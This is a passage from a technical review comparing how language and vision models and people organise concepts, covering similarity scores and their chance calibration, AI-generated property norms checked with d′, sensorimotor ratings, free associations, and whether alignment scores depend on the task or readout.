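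For the first score, the researchers averaged the ratings of each type of sentence on each question and correlated the models' averages with people's. For the second, they treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a vector, calculated the distances between sentences and compared the distances by RSA. They ran the models with two prompts, the second of which set stricter rules for the format of the answer:

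| Model | Ratings, first prompt | Structure, first prompt | Ratings, second prompt | Structure, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the models matched people's ratings more closely than they matched the structure of those ratings. The exception was Llama with the first prompt.

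A model's average rating can match the human average even when the model disagrees with people about individual items. If people rate one joke 8 for sarcasm and another 2, while a model rates them 2 and 8, both averages are 5, even though the model ranks the jokes in the opposite order.

But the gap is hard to interpret, because the two correlations contain different amounts of noise. Averaging over many sentences removes much of the random variation in ratings that remains in distances between single sentences. Each score should be compared with how well people match one another on it. Bollepally and colleagues split the participants into two groups to measure this, but they report correlations between the groups' structures of 0.95 to 1.00 with the results for the first prompt and 0.75 to 0.85 with those for the second, even though only the models' prompt had changed. If the lower range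 is the ceiling, GPT-4's 0.64 is much closer to the best possible score than if the higher range is.

Bollepally and colleagues show that agreement on averages does not guarantee agreement about individual sentences. They also conclude that similar answers can come from different internal representations, but their data can't establish this because they calculated both scores from ratings and did not examine any activations.

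### Calibrating scores against chance

Guessing always gives an odd-one-out accuracy of 33.3%, but the chance level of other scores depends on the model. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the most common version of CKA rises with the number of entries in a model's vectors, even when two systems are unrelated. For random vectors with d₁ and d₂ independent entries and n items, it is about

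√[ d₁ d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂)) ]

With the 1,854 THINGS objects and a human space of 66 dimensions, a random model with 768 entries would have a CKA of about 0.10, and one with 4,096 entries about 0.15. The wider model would seem more humanlike, although neither model contains any information about the objects.

Searching for the best layer also raises a score, because each layer is another chance to match human judgments by luck. A network with 40 layers gets four times as many chances as one with 10. This affects every score in this section, including accuracy.

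To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items many times, recalculate the score each time and find the threshold t that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

max[ (observed − t) / (1 − t), 0 ]

If the observed CKA is 0.40 and the threshold t is 0.25, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.2. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything below the threshold scores 0. If researchers report the best layer, they have to apply each shuffle to all layers and take the highest score each time, because calibrating each layer separately and then choosing the highest score still favors deeper networks.

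Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that more capable models develop increasingly similar representations. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images and their captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For a distance based on Procrustes analysis, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

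A score based on neighbors was much more robust. It measures how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors the two models share. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the second half of this conclusion. Unlike CKA, the neighbor score compares only nearby items and does not use exact distances. To separate these two differences, the researchers linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, and counted the links that two models shared. This score covers the whole arrangement but still does not use exact distances. It also rose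 with ability after calibration. When the researchers required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, the scores dropped and the trend flattened. The same happened with the neighbor score. So models seem to be similar in which items are related, both nearby and across the whole space, and much less similar in how far apart the items are.

Both studies compared models only with each other, but the correction applies equally to human similarity judgments. It matters most when a study compares models of different sizes or reports only the best layer. However, it removes only the agreement expected from shuffling all the items, so a model that has learned only the difference between animals and boats would still get a high calibrated score unless the researchers shuffled items only within each category.

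## Comparing the properties that people and models attribute to concepts

Similarity judgments show which things people find alike, but not why. Someone who groups a dog with a wolf may be thinking of their fur, teeth or ancestry, and the judgment is the same in each case. Tables of properties, called property norms, can supply the reasons. The two systems in the earlier fruit example have matching similarities, but the one that registers color would list "is red" for a strawberry, and the one that registers taste would list "is sweet".

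### Listing and verifying properties

Researchers first ask people to list a concept's properties. They then merge different wordings of the same property and enter the results in a table with one row per concept and one column per property. The McRae norms, from 2005, cover 541 concrete nouns and about 2,500 properties. According to *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023), each cell holds the number of participants who named that property for that noun, and most cells are zero. The similar CSLB norms, from the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain, cover 638 concepts.

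The Leuven norms, from Belgium, add a second step called verification. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) describes both steps. First, 1,003 people listed ten properties for each of several words, which produced about 2,600 properties for 295 animals and artifacts. Four raters then made hundreds of thousands of judgments about whether a particular property was true of a particular concept.

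Verification is worth the effort because people leave out much of what they know when listing properties. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, give the example of "has a long neck". Most people list it for giraffes and swans but little else, but when asked, most agree that it is also true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello.

Such omissions change the similarities between concepts. If a cell contains 1 when a concept has a property and 0 when it does not, the cosine of two concepts is the number of properties they share, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. If people list four properties for a dog and four for a wolf, with two in common, the cosine is 2/√(4 × 4), or 0.5. If verification then adds four properties true of both that nobody listed, such as "has lungs", the cosine rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

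Even verified norms are incomplete, because raters only judge properties that somebody listed for at least one concept. If the concepts were all tools, probably nobody would list "lays eggs". *Feature2Vec* (2019) likewise notes that a property predicted by a model is not necessarily wrong because it is missing from the norms. Norms also record what people say about a concept, which may not be what guides their choice of an odd one out.

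### Asking a language model for properties

Language models can make such lists quickly. In an early example, *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen and Hebart (2022) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to list properties of all 1,854 THINGS objects. They showed it three example questions with answers from the McRae norms, then asked about a new object. They repeated this 30 times with different examples and removed properties that rarely came up for an object.

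To compare these norms with human ones, they used each to predict people's similarity judgments for the 317 objects that all three sets covered:

| Norms | Concepts | Different properties | Properties per concept | Correlation with THINGS similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 541 | 2,524 | 13.4 | 0.56 |
| CSLB | 638 | 5,929 | 35.5 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3 | 1,854 | 11,683 | 67.4 | 0.62 |

GPT-3's lists predicted human similarity judgments about as well as the better human norms, and the two mostly explained the same part of the variation. The finer groupings differed somewhat. Farm animals formed a cluster in the GPT-3 norms but were more scattered in the CSLB norms, while dangerous animals clustered more closely in the CSLB norms. The examples in the prompt make the result harder to interpret because, as Hansen and Hebart acknowledge, GPT-3 may have imitated the way people write such lists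 instead of producing all the properties it had learned.

Unlike Hansen and Hebart, Suresh and colleagues added a verification step in their 2023 study. They used GPT-3 and 30 concepts from the Leuven norms, 15 of them tools and 15 reptiles or amphibians. They asked the model five times to list the features of each concept, with some randomness in its answers, and obtained 580 different properties. They then asked it about every combination of concept and property, for example "In one word, Yes/No: Are alligators ectothermic?", this time with deterministic decoding.

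The table had 17,400 cells, one for each pairing of 30 concepts with 580 properties. GPT-3's lists filled 786 cells (4.5%), and verification raised this to 7,845 (45%). The average number of properties per concept rose from 26 to about 262.

### Unlisted knowledge or a bias toward "yes"?

One explanation for this tenfold increase is that GPT-3, like people, could correctly confirm many properties it had not listed. For example, it may have listed "has scales" for a cobra but not for a gecko, yet answered correctly when asked about the gecko. The other explanation is that it tended to answer "yes" whatever the question.

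The size of the increase can't show whether there is a bias. If every property applied to all the tools and none of the reptiles, or the reverse, exactly half of the cells would be filled. So 45% is possible without bias, but it is high, because many properties of a chameleon or a vacuum cleaner don't apply to the other reptiles or tools.

Suresh and colleagues found that the verified table matched the human one better than GPT-3's original lists did. Random "yes" answers would be unlikely to improve the match, so many of the new entries must be informative. In three dimensions, similarities from the verified table explained 89% of the variance in those from the Leuven norms, but much of that 89% could come from separating tools from reptiles.

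A better test uses questions to which people have already given a clear answer. The hit rate is the share of true properties that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false ones that it accepts. Signal detection theory combines them into a score called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(5%) is −1.64. Three imaginary models with the same hit rate can have very different scores:

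| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the properties | 95% | 5% | 3.29 |
| Knows less and leans toward "yes" | 95% | 40% | 1.90 |
| Says "yes" regardless | 95% | 95% | 0 |

All three would fill in most of the properties that people had left out, but the last would do so without using any knowledge. A researcher who has no human answers could also ask each question in reverse. If a model answers "yes" to both "Do geckos have scales?" and "Do geckos lack scales?", its answers don't reflect knowledge.

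Suresh and colleagues used d′ to build a much larger set of norms called NOVA. Fifty people listed properties for 786 concepts, and the researchers kept about 8,200 properties. Another 556 people checked 10,545 pairs of a concept and a property. At least five people judged each pair, and they were unanimous on 6,122 pairs, which the researchers used as the answer key for testing language models.

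GPT-4o had the highest d′ of any single model. Flan-T5 XXL, an open model that was cheaper to run, came second but answered "true" too readily. The researchers therefore had Flan-T5 judge all of the roughly 6.4 million pairs that people had not listed, and had GPT-4o recheck only those that Flan-T5 accepted. On the test pairs, this combination had a d′ above 3, higher than that of GPT-4o alone.

Rechecking matters because most concept–property pairs are false, so even a model with a high d′ can produce a table whose entries are mostly wrong. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 pairs are true. A model with a d′ of 3 and no bias accepts 93.3% of the true pairs and 6.7% of the false ones, which gives about 467 correct entries and 635 wrong ones. A model with the same d′ but a stricter threshold might accept 75% of the true pairs and 1% of the false ones, which gives 375 correct entries and 95 wrong ones.

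The average NOVA concept has about 700 properties, compared with 20 in the human lists. Flan-T5 reportedly accepted 534,010 pairs, or 679 per concept. Adding the 20 listed properties gives 699, so either GPT-4o rejected almost nothing, or the reported number is what remained after its check. The d′ is based only on pairs on which people were unanimous, so it doesn't measure how well the models handle the roughly 40% of judged pairs on which people disagreed.

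To test NOVA against new similarity judgments, the researchers chose 1,424 anchored triplets on which NOVA and the human lists disagreed. The majority of 31 students agreed with NOVA on 86.2% of them. In one triplet, the accordion was closer to the flute in NOVA but closer to the geyser in the human lists. Short lists are likely to produce such oddities, because 78% of the properties in the human lists belonged to a single concept and so could not link it to any other. The result shows that people's lists miss much of what they know, but it doesn't show how well NOVA would do on ordinary triplets. And because language models filled in most of its cells, NOVA can't represent people in a comparison between people and language models.

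Feature lists from language models are prone to significant error, so Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers (2023), in *Human-machine cooperation for semantic feature listing*, combined such lists with a model of human word meanings that had learned from a limited amount of human data.

### Properties of abstract concepts

All of these norms are mainly or entirely about objects. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for properties of abstract concepts such as justice. They gave the models 293 nouns from an earlier study of people and asked ten times for four properties of each. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations.

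To score a model, the researchers calculated what share of the properties it gave for each noun fell into each of four categories. For each category, they correlated the model's shares with people's across the 293 nouns, then averaged the four correlations. A model scores higher if, like people, it mentions feelings more for "grief" than for "theory". The best model scored 0.38, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models agreed with one another more than with people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states.

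The gap is too large to be an effect of the sorting, since the average score changed by only about 0.01 when two of the researchers sorted the answers of three models by hand. The nouns came from a German study, so translation may have lowered the scores, but a second experiment with 235 abstract words from a different study gave almost the same result (0.37, with a ceiling of 0.92).

The models did much better when the researchers named the dimensions. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they related a word to emotion or to sound. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people, close to the ceiling of 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. As with the giraffe's neck, the models can recognize a property that they do not list. People also omit properties, but the low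 listing scores show that models and people omit different ones.

Chlapanis and colleagues also separated the internal activations of two small Google models, both versions of Gemma 3, into simpler components. For most dimensions, they found a component whose activity correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, so the information is at least partly present in these models. Versions that hadn't been trained to follow instructions were moderately closer to people in the listing task, which suggests that this training may make the models less likely to express the information.

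### Sensory and motor ratings

Ratings avoid the problem of omission, since every word gets a number on every dimension. For the Lancaster norms, people rated about 40,000 English words from 0 to 5 on how strongly they experience the concept through each of six senses and through actions of each of five parts of the body. For the Glasgow norms, people rated 5,553 words on dimensions less tied to the body, such as valence (how good or bad something is), arousal and concreteness.

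Researchers can use these ratings to study how much a system can learn about the physical world from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people with two models trained only on text (GPT-3.5 and PaLM) and two also trained on images (GPT-4 and Gemini). Each model rated 4,442 words in four separate runs. The models received nearly the same instructions as people, but they tended to respond that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how "human beings" experience each concept.

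For each dimension, they compared how well a model agreed with individual people with how well those people agreed with one another. The table counts the comparisons in which the model's agreement was not significantly lower:

| Dimensions | Comparisons | Model about as close as another person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Actions | 20 | 2 |

All six successes on the senses and actions came from GPT-4. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for valence, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm.

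Using RSA, Xu and colleagues also found that the models' arrangement of words was least humanlike, or nearly so, for actions. This may be partly because people disagree more about actions. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026), Trott and Bergen report that one person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at about 0.64 for the senses but only 0.47 for actions. The comparison in the table accounts for this disagreement by using agreement among people as its benchmark.

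The instructions may also have contributed, because people saw a diagram of the body parts while the models read a description. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), another evaluation based on the Lancaster norms, left out the body-part ratings for this reason.

Ambiguous words are a problem for ratings, as they were for the triplet comparison. Trott and Bergen had people rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each. They found that ratings of a word on its own mostly reflect its dominant meaning, such as a wooden table rather than a table of data. GPT-4's ratings of the words in sentences matched people's reasonably well.

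### Does training on images help?

GPT-4 was closer to people than GPT-3.5, especially on visual dimensions. In an earlier report on the two models, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation with people rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for vision, but only from 0.38 to 0.58 for actions with the foot or leg.

To test whether images caused the improvement, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each of the 18 dimensions is related to vision in people's ratings. How easily people can imagine something is closely related to how strongly they experience it by sight (0.69), but how strongly they experience it by taste is not (0.01). The dimensions most closely related to vision improved most, as expected if images were the cause. The strength of the relation explained 70% of the variance in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variance in Gemini's over PaLM.

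This pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the models in each pair differ in much more than images, and their developers have not disclosed all the differences. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs about as well as GPT-4, so images can't be the only way to reach that level. Studdiford and colleagues similarly found that training on images made little difference to models' agreement with people in the triplet task.

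Accepting images doesn't guarantee good ratings either. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between people's visual ratings and those of GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images. Further training on human ratings raised the model's RSA score from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than the ratings of particular words. But training on human judgments presented as questions and answers barely improved its ratings, so some of the gain from training on ratings may come from learning how people use the rating scale.

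A model might also have relevant knowledge but use it badly. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) argues that adding images to training mainly helps models use the knowledge they already have about categories. If the same is true of sensory properties, images could improve a model's ratings without changing its concepts much.

### Free associations

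In a free-association task, people see a word and respond with the first words that come to mind. The responses need not be properties or similar things; someone might respond to "dog" with "leash". The Small World of Words norms were collected by asking people for three responses to each word. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) describes them as the largest such collection in English. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave the same roughly 12,000 words to the language models Mistral, Llama3 and Haiku to produce matching norms.

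Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared human and model associations for three lists of words from theories of personality, stereotypes and morality. They formed networks by linking each word to its associations. Fewer than half of the words in these networks appeared in both the human and model versions. People gave fewer responses but used a wider range of words.

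Zhang and Ma then tested how well the similarity of words' associations predicts their ratings of valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness. If "funeral" and "coffin" bring similar words to mind, they should also have similar ratings. Human associations gave the best predictions on all four dimensions. Among the models, Mistral-7b generally did best on the three emotional dimensions and Claude 3.5 Haiku on concreteness.

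The human associations had an advantage because the ratings came from people as well. They also combined many people's responses, whereas each set of model associations came from a single model, which may explain the models' narrower vocabulary. The three models were small or inexpensive, and the words did not name everyday objects, so stronger models might do better, especially on objects. Even so, a model's associations can be a poor guide to how it would rate words directly. In the study by Xu and colleagues, even GPT-3.5's direct ratings of valence correlated with people's at 0.90.

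## Checking whether the result depends on the task and the readout

A score for agreement between a model and people usually comes from one task and one readout, the method used to obtain the model's similarities. If another task would have given a very different score, the first score reflects the task as much as the model. Researchers can check this by keeping the concepts the same and changing the task or the readout.

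### Three tasks with the same 30 concepts

Suresh and colleagues did this in their 2023 study of 15 tools and 15 reptiles or amphibians. They built three human concept spaces:

- **Features.** They used the Leuven norms, for which Dutch-speaking Belgians had listed and verified properties.
- **Triplets.** Eighteen online workers in the United States each saw 200 anchored triplets of English words and chose the word closer in meaning to the reference.
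- **Ratings.** Ten online workers in the United States rated all 435 pairs from 1 ("extremely dissimilar") to 7 ("extremely similar").

The researchers placed the concepts in a three-dimensional space for each task and used a squared Procrustes correlation to measure how much variance each space explained in the others. Human features and triplets explained 96% of each other's variance, features and ratings 84%, and triplets and ratings 72%. The groups also differed in language and country, which makes the agreement more impressive.

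GPT-3 then did the same tasks. The table shows how much of the variance in each human space its answers explained:

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

A researcher using only features would have concluded that GPT-3 organizes these concepts much as people do, while one using only ratings would have concluded that it does not. GPT-3's spaces also matched one another less closely than the human spaces did. Its features and triplets explained 72% of each other's variance, but its ratings explained less than half of the variance in either.

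Two open models from Google also did the triplets and ratings, and some of their answers were strange. Both judged a shovel to be more similar to an alligator than to a spanner. When asked whether a caiman or a crocodile was more similar to a shovel, one of them answered "dangerous". Prompting models to reason step by step made their judgments more like people's, but only some became more consistent across tasks, and none became as consistent as people.

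Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a conceptual "core" that supports many tasks and changes little with context. A model like GPT-3 computes each word's vector partly from the surrounding text, so it may have no such core, and a new prompt may reorganize its concepts.

### Is the evidence strong enough?

Most of the inconsistency comes from GPT-3's ratings. Without them, the only comparison left is between features and triplets, where the figure is 96% for people and 72% for GPT-3. That gap is sizable, but people's triplets and ratings also explain 72% of each other. Suresh and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they write that no two GPT-3 spaces agree as well as the human ones do. They tested the human figures against chance, which doesn't establish that the gap between people and GPT-3 is reliable. They also conclude that GPT-3's triplets did not match the human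 feature norms well, although their own figure for that match is 82%.

Ratings were the least consistent task for people too, and GPT-3's ratings may have been noisier than theirs. The human ratings are averages over ten people, and Suresh and colleagues report a reliability of 0.98 for them. They report no reliability for GPT-3's ratings and don't mention asking it about any pair more than once. If GPT-3 gave one whole number per pair, its ratings of the 435 pairs could take only seven different values.

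Noise alone can lower the correlation between two tasks, even when both measure the same structure. If repeats of the triplet task correlate at 0.9 with each other and repeats of the rating task at only 0.4, the expected correlation between the tasks is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. A low correlation between GPT-3's ratings and its triplet choices could mean that its concepts change with the task, or only that it uses a seven-point scale badly.

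The choice of concepts may have made people look more consistent than they are. Most of the structure in the human triplets and ratings was the division between tools and reptiles. If this division accounted for 90% of the variance in two spaces, each would explain at least 81% of the other's variance (0.9²), even if they had nothing in common within each group. Comparing the spaces separately for tools and for reptiles would show how much of the finer structure stays the same when the task changes.

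GPT-3 is also several generations old, and no one appears to have repeated all three tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. In the largest recent test, Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 open models and GPT-5.4 with the THINGS data. They used only triplets, but they checked their results in other ways. For one of the models closest to people, they collected 1.2 million triplets covering all 1,854 concepts, and the model's agreement with people on the 128 selected concepts did not change significantly. When they repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words, largely the same features of a model predicted its agreement with people. Their three scores also correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 across models. Their main results therefore seem to depend little on the items or the score, but because they used only one task, they can't tell whether the results depend on it.

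*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested whether vectors from one model, LLaMA3-70B, could predict people's similarity ratings, their odd-one-out choices for THINGS, their categories, and their ratings of items on particular features. This design can show that one set of vectors contains information relevant to many tasks. But it doesn't test whether the model's own answers agree across tasks, because only the human task changes.

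Some evidence suggests that recent models' answers still depend on the task. In the study of abstract concepts by Chlapanis and colleagues, models answered much more like people when rating words than when listing properties. But the study compared models with people on each task rather than comparing each model's answers across tasks, so it doesn't settle the question of a core.

A proper replication with thirty concepts would take 33,060 questions per model, fewer than the 35,000 that Studdiford and colleagues asked each of theirs. Thirty concepts give 12,180 anchored triplets. The model would answer every triplet with the options in both orders, and rate every pair of concepts ten times in each order.

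### A model's answers and its activations

The readout can matter as much as the task. Schiekiera and colleagues examined how much of a model's internal arrangement of concepts a researcher could recover from its answers alone. They compared the answers of eight open models with the same models' activations, using 5,000 nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

In the forced-choice task, the 4,999 other nouns were split into 313 lists of up to 16 for each noun, and the model picked two words from each list, giving 626 responses per noun. In the free-association task, the model gave five words for each noun and repeated this 126 times, giving almost the same number, 630. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar responses.

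The researchers correlated these similarities with the cosines between the model's activations, and did the same with similarities from other sources. The table gives averages over models, layers and the four kinds of text from which they took activations:

| Source of similarities | Correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
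| FastText, an older system with one fixed vector per word | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an early language model | 0.11 |

A model's activations resembled other models' activations more than they resembled its own answers, so changing the readout made a bigger difference than changing the model. Noise probably explains part of this, because the similarity to other models is averaged over many layers and seven networks, while the answers come from a limited number of trials.

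The answers did contain some information specific to the model. When the researchers predicted the similarities of new words from FastText, BERT and the other models, adding the forced choices increased the explained variance by about 2 percentage points on average, and adding free associations increased it by 0.2 points.

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the advantage of forced choice to its denser data. Free associations can be any words, so two nouns often have few responses in common. If a model responds to "dog" with "leash" and "bark", and to "wolf" with "howl" and "pack", the two nouns share no responses and their similarity is zero. In the forced-choice task, the model has to compare both nouns with "fox" and "coyote", and if it picks these words for both, the similarity appears in the data.

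Another of their results fits this explanation. They checked what share of a noun's nearest neighbors in the activations were also its nearest neighbors in the answers. For the five nearest, the overlap was 20% with forced choice and 18% with free association. With 200 neighbors, it rose to 29% for forced choice, while for free association it was highest with five. Closely related nouns tend to share some associations, but most other pairs may share too few to tell a weak similarity from none.

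The tasks differ in their instructions as well as their density. Forced choice involves picking words that are similar or related, while free association involves giving whatever comes to mind. One could test the role of density directly by deleting forced choices at random until the data were as sparse as the associations. If forced choice still matched the activations better, density could not be the whole explanation. The advantage of forced choice also depends on the concepts. It was about 0.30 for nouns that name thoughts, attributes and feelings, but only 0.13 for plants, animals and food.

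The text around the noun affects which layer best matches the forced choices and how close the match is. In the early and middle layers, the correlation was 0.47 with short prompts and 0.31 with vectors averaged over web sentences. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging mixes different senses and topics. A study that picked one layer and one kind of text in advance could therefore find a much better or worse match, depending on that choice, for the same model and answers.

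None of these comparisons involved people, so they don't show whether forced choice produces more humanlike results, even though it may be the better way to learn about a model's activations.

### Judging the same objects by size or by kind

Even within one task, the wording of the question can change the concept space. Studdiford and colleagues tested this with the 46 round objects, 25 artifacts and 21 fruits or vegetables. The two groups cover similar ranges of size, so an object's kind gives little clue to its size. People judged which of two objects was more like a third, either in size or in kind. Three open models answered the same two questions and a neutral one that asked only which object was more similar.

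The table gives the Procrustes correlations between the models' spaces and the human ones:

| Model | Neutral prompt, human kind | Neutral prompt, human size | Kind prompt, human kind | Size prompt, human size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

With the neutral prompt, all three models were closer to people's judgments of kind than to their judgments of size, and their answers were correct for kind more often than for size. This default may not be a difference from people, because nobody asked the human participants the neutral question, and they might also have judged mostly by kind.

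Prompting the models to judge size did not reliably bring them closer to people's size judgments. The correlation with people's judgments rose for the larger Gemma model, hardly changed for the smaller one, and fell from 0.57 to 0.34 for Qwen. But when measured against the objects' real average diameters, the models' size judgments were much more accurate with prompting than with the other methods tested, which changed the activations directly. Some methods matched human accuracy even though the resulting spaces were not very humanlike.

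A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose people judge the size of four objects but still keep fruits a little closer to fruits:

| Object | People: size | People: kind | Model: size | Model: kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grape | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| marble | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| orange | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| baseball | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

When asked whether a baseball or a grape is closer in size to an orange, both people and the model choose the baseball. They also agree on every other triplet in which one option is clearly closer in size. But the model's space explains only 64% of the variance in the human space, because it no longer separates fruits from artifacts. A model can therefore score lower on alignment because it follows the instruction more strictly than people do. Studdiford and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that people's spaces for these objects keep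 some similarities when the question changes, which makes it plausible.

The models received only one ordering of each trial, so some of the disagreement could also come from position bias. Repeating the trials with the two options swapped would show whether it does.

### Giving an image model the missing context

People and models may also seem to disagree because the people saw something that the model did not. In the trial with the dog, the cart and the canoe, the model did not see the photograph of a deer. Born and colleagues measured how much such images matter across 125,710 test triplets. They used three image models, each in its original form and in a version trained further to match human similarity judgments.

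They compared three ways of choosing the odd one out. The simplest used the model's vectors unchanged. Another applied a transformation fitted to people's choices, which was the same for every triplet. The last also adjusted the weights according to the context image:

| Image model | Unchanged | Fitted, no context | Fitted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
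| DINOv2, further trained | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, further trained | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, further trained | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Born and colleagues summarize the gain from context as "up to" 15%. This is a relative figure. For the further-trained SigLIP, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.5%, which is 9 percentage points, or 15% of 59.5%. Their statistical analysis puts the gain at 7.9 to 9.2 points across the six models. (The accuracies in the table imply slightly different gains for some of them, from 6.7 to 10 points.)

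A researcher who leaves out the context can considerably underestimate a model's agreement with people. But the result doesn't show how much context changes people's judgments of similarity. Participants had to pick the images most similar to the deer, so a model that isn't shown the deer is missing part of the question.

A model could also use the deer without adjusting any weights. Suppose the deer's cosine is 0.6 with the dog, 0.4 with the cart, and 0.1 with the canoe. If the model leaves out the image least similar to the deer, it leaves out the canoe, as people did, without changing any cosine. Neither comparison without context used the deer this way. Some of the 9 points may therefore come from including the deer, and the rest from letting it change how the other images relate to one another. Testing a fixed space that includes the deer would separate the two effects.

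### Measurement error or sensitivity to context?

This variation could be measurement error, meaning that the model has one arrangement of concepts, which ratings, associations and choices measure with different biases and amounts of noise. Or the model may actually treat concepts differently when the question changes, as people do.

Repeating a task helps to distinguish them. If r_AB is the correlation between similarities from tasks A and B, and r_AA and r_BB are the correlations between repeats of each task, the correlation corrected for noise is

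r_corrected = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

Suppose r_AB is 0.6. If repeats of the two tasks correlate at 0.9 and 0.4, the corrected value is 1, so noise explains all of the disagreement. If they correlate at 0.95 and 0.9, the corrected value is only 0.65, so the tasks produce different similarities. The correction assumes that errors are independent across repeats, but a model that always favors the first option makes the same error each time. Repeats should therefore vary the order of the options and the wording of the question.

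There is good evidence that context changes models' representations in an orderly way. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied 23 models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They subtracted a word's vector in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: dog", from its vector in a sentence about, for example, the concept's sensory properties. If the vector is (2, 1) in the neutral sentence and (3, 3) in the other, context has moved "dog" by (1, 2).

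Across about 1,000 words, no single direction accounted for most of these movements. In the four models examined most closely, words with many close neighbors in meaning tended to move less, and concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones. The correlations were modest, about −0.2 to −0.4.

Hu and colleagues then used movements in one model to predict movements in three others. To predict how "dog" would move in another model, they found words that moved like "dog" in the first model and averaged those words' movements in the other, giving more weight to closer matches. The predictions were clearly better than chance, which would not happen if the movements in the first model were only random error. Shuffling the weights removed nearly all of the effect.

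But the study compared models only with one another, so its results don't show that the changes are humanlike. Models trained on similar text could all respond to a sentence's wording in a way that no person would. The results also don't establish a stable core. Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts are stable because the relations among them stay consistent, but their main evidence is that different models agree when given the same context. A core in the sense of Suresh and colleagues would require a single model's arrangement of concepts to stay similar when the context changes.

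People's concepts may not have such a core either. Hu and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by the psychologists Casasanto and Lupyan, "All concepts are ad hoc concepts". Tversky's participants changed their answers when one country in the set changed, and people judging round objects gave different answers when asked about size than when asked about kind. The high agreement between human tasks in the study of tools and reptiles shows that some large distinctions hold across tasks, though the details may still vary considerably.

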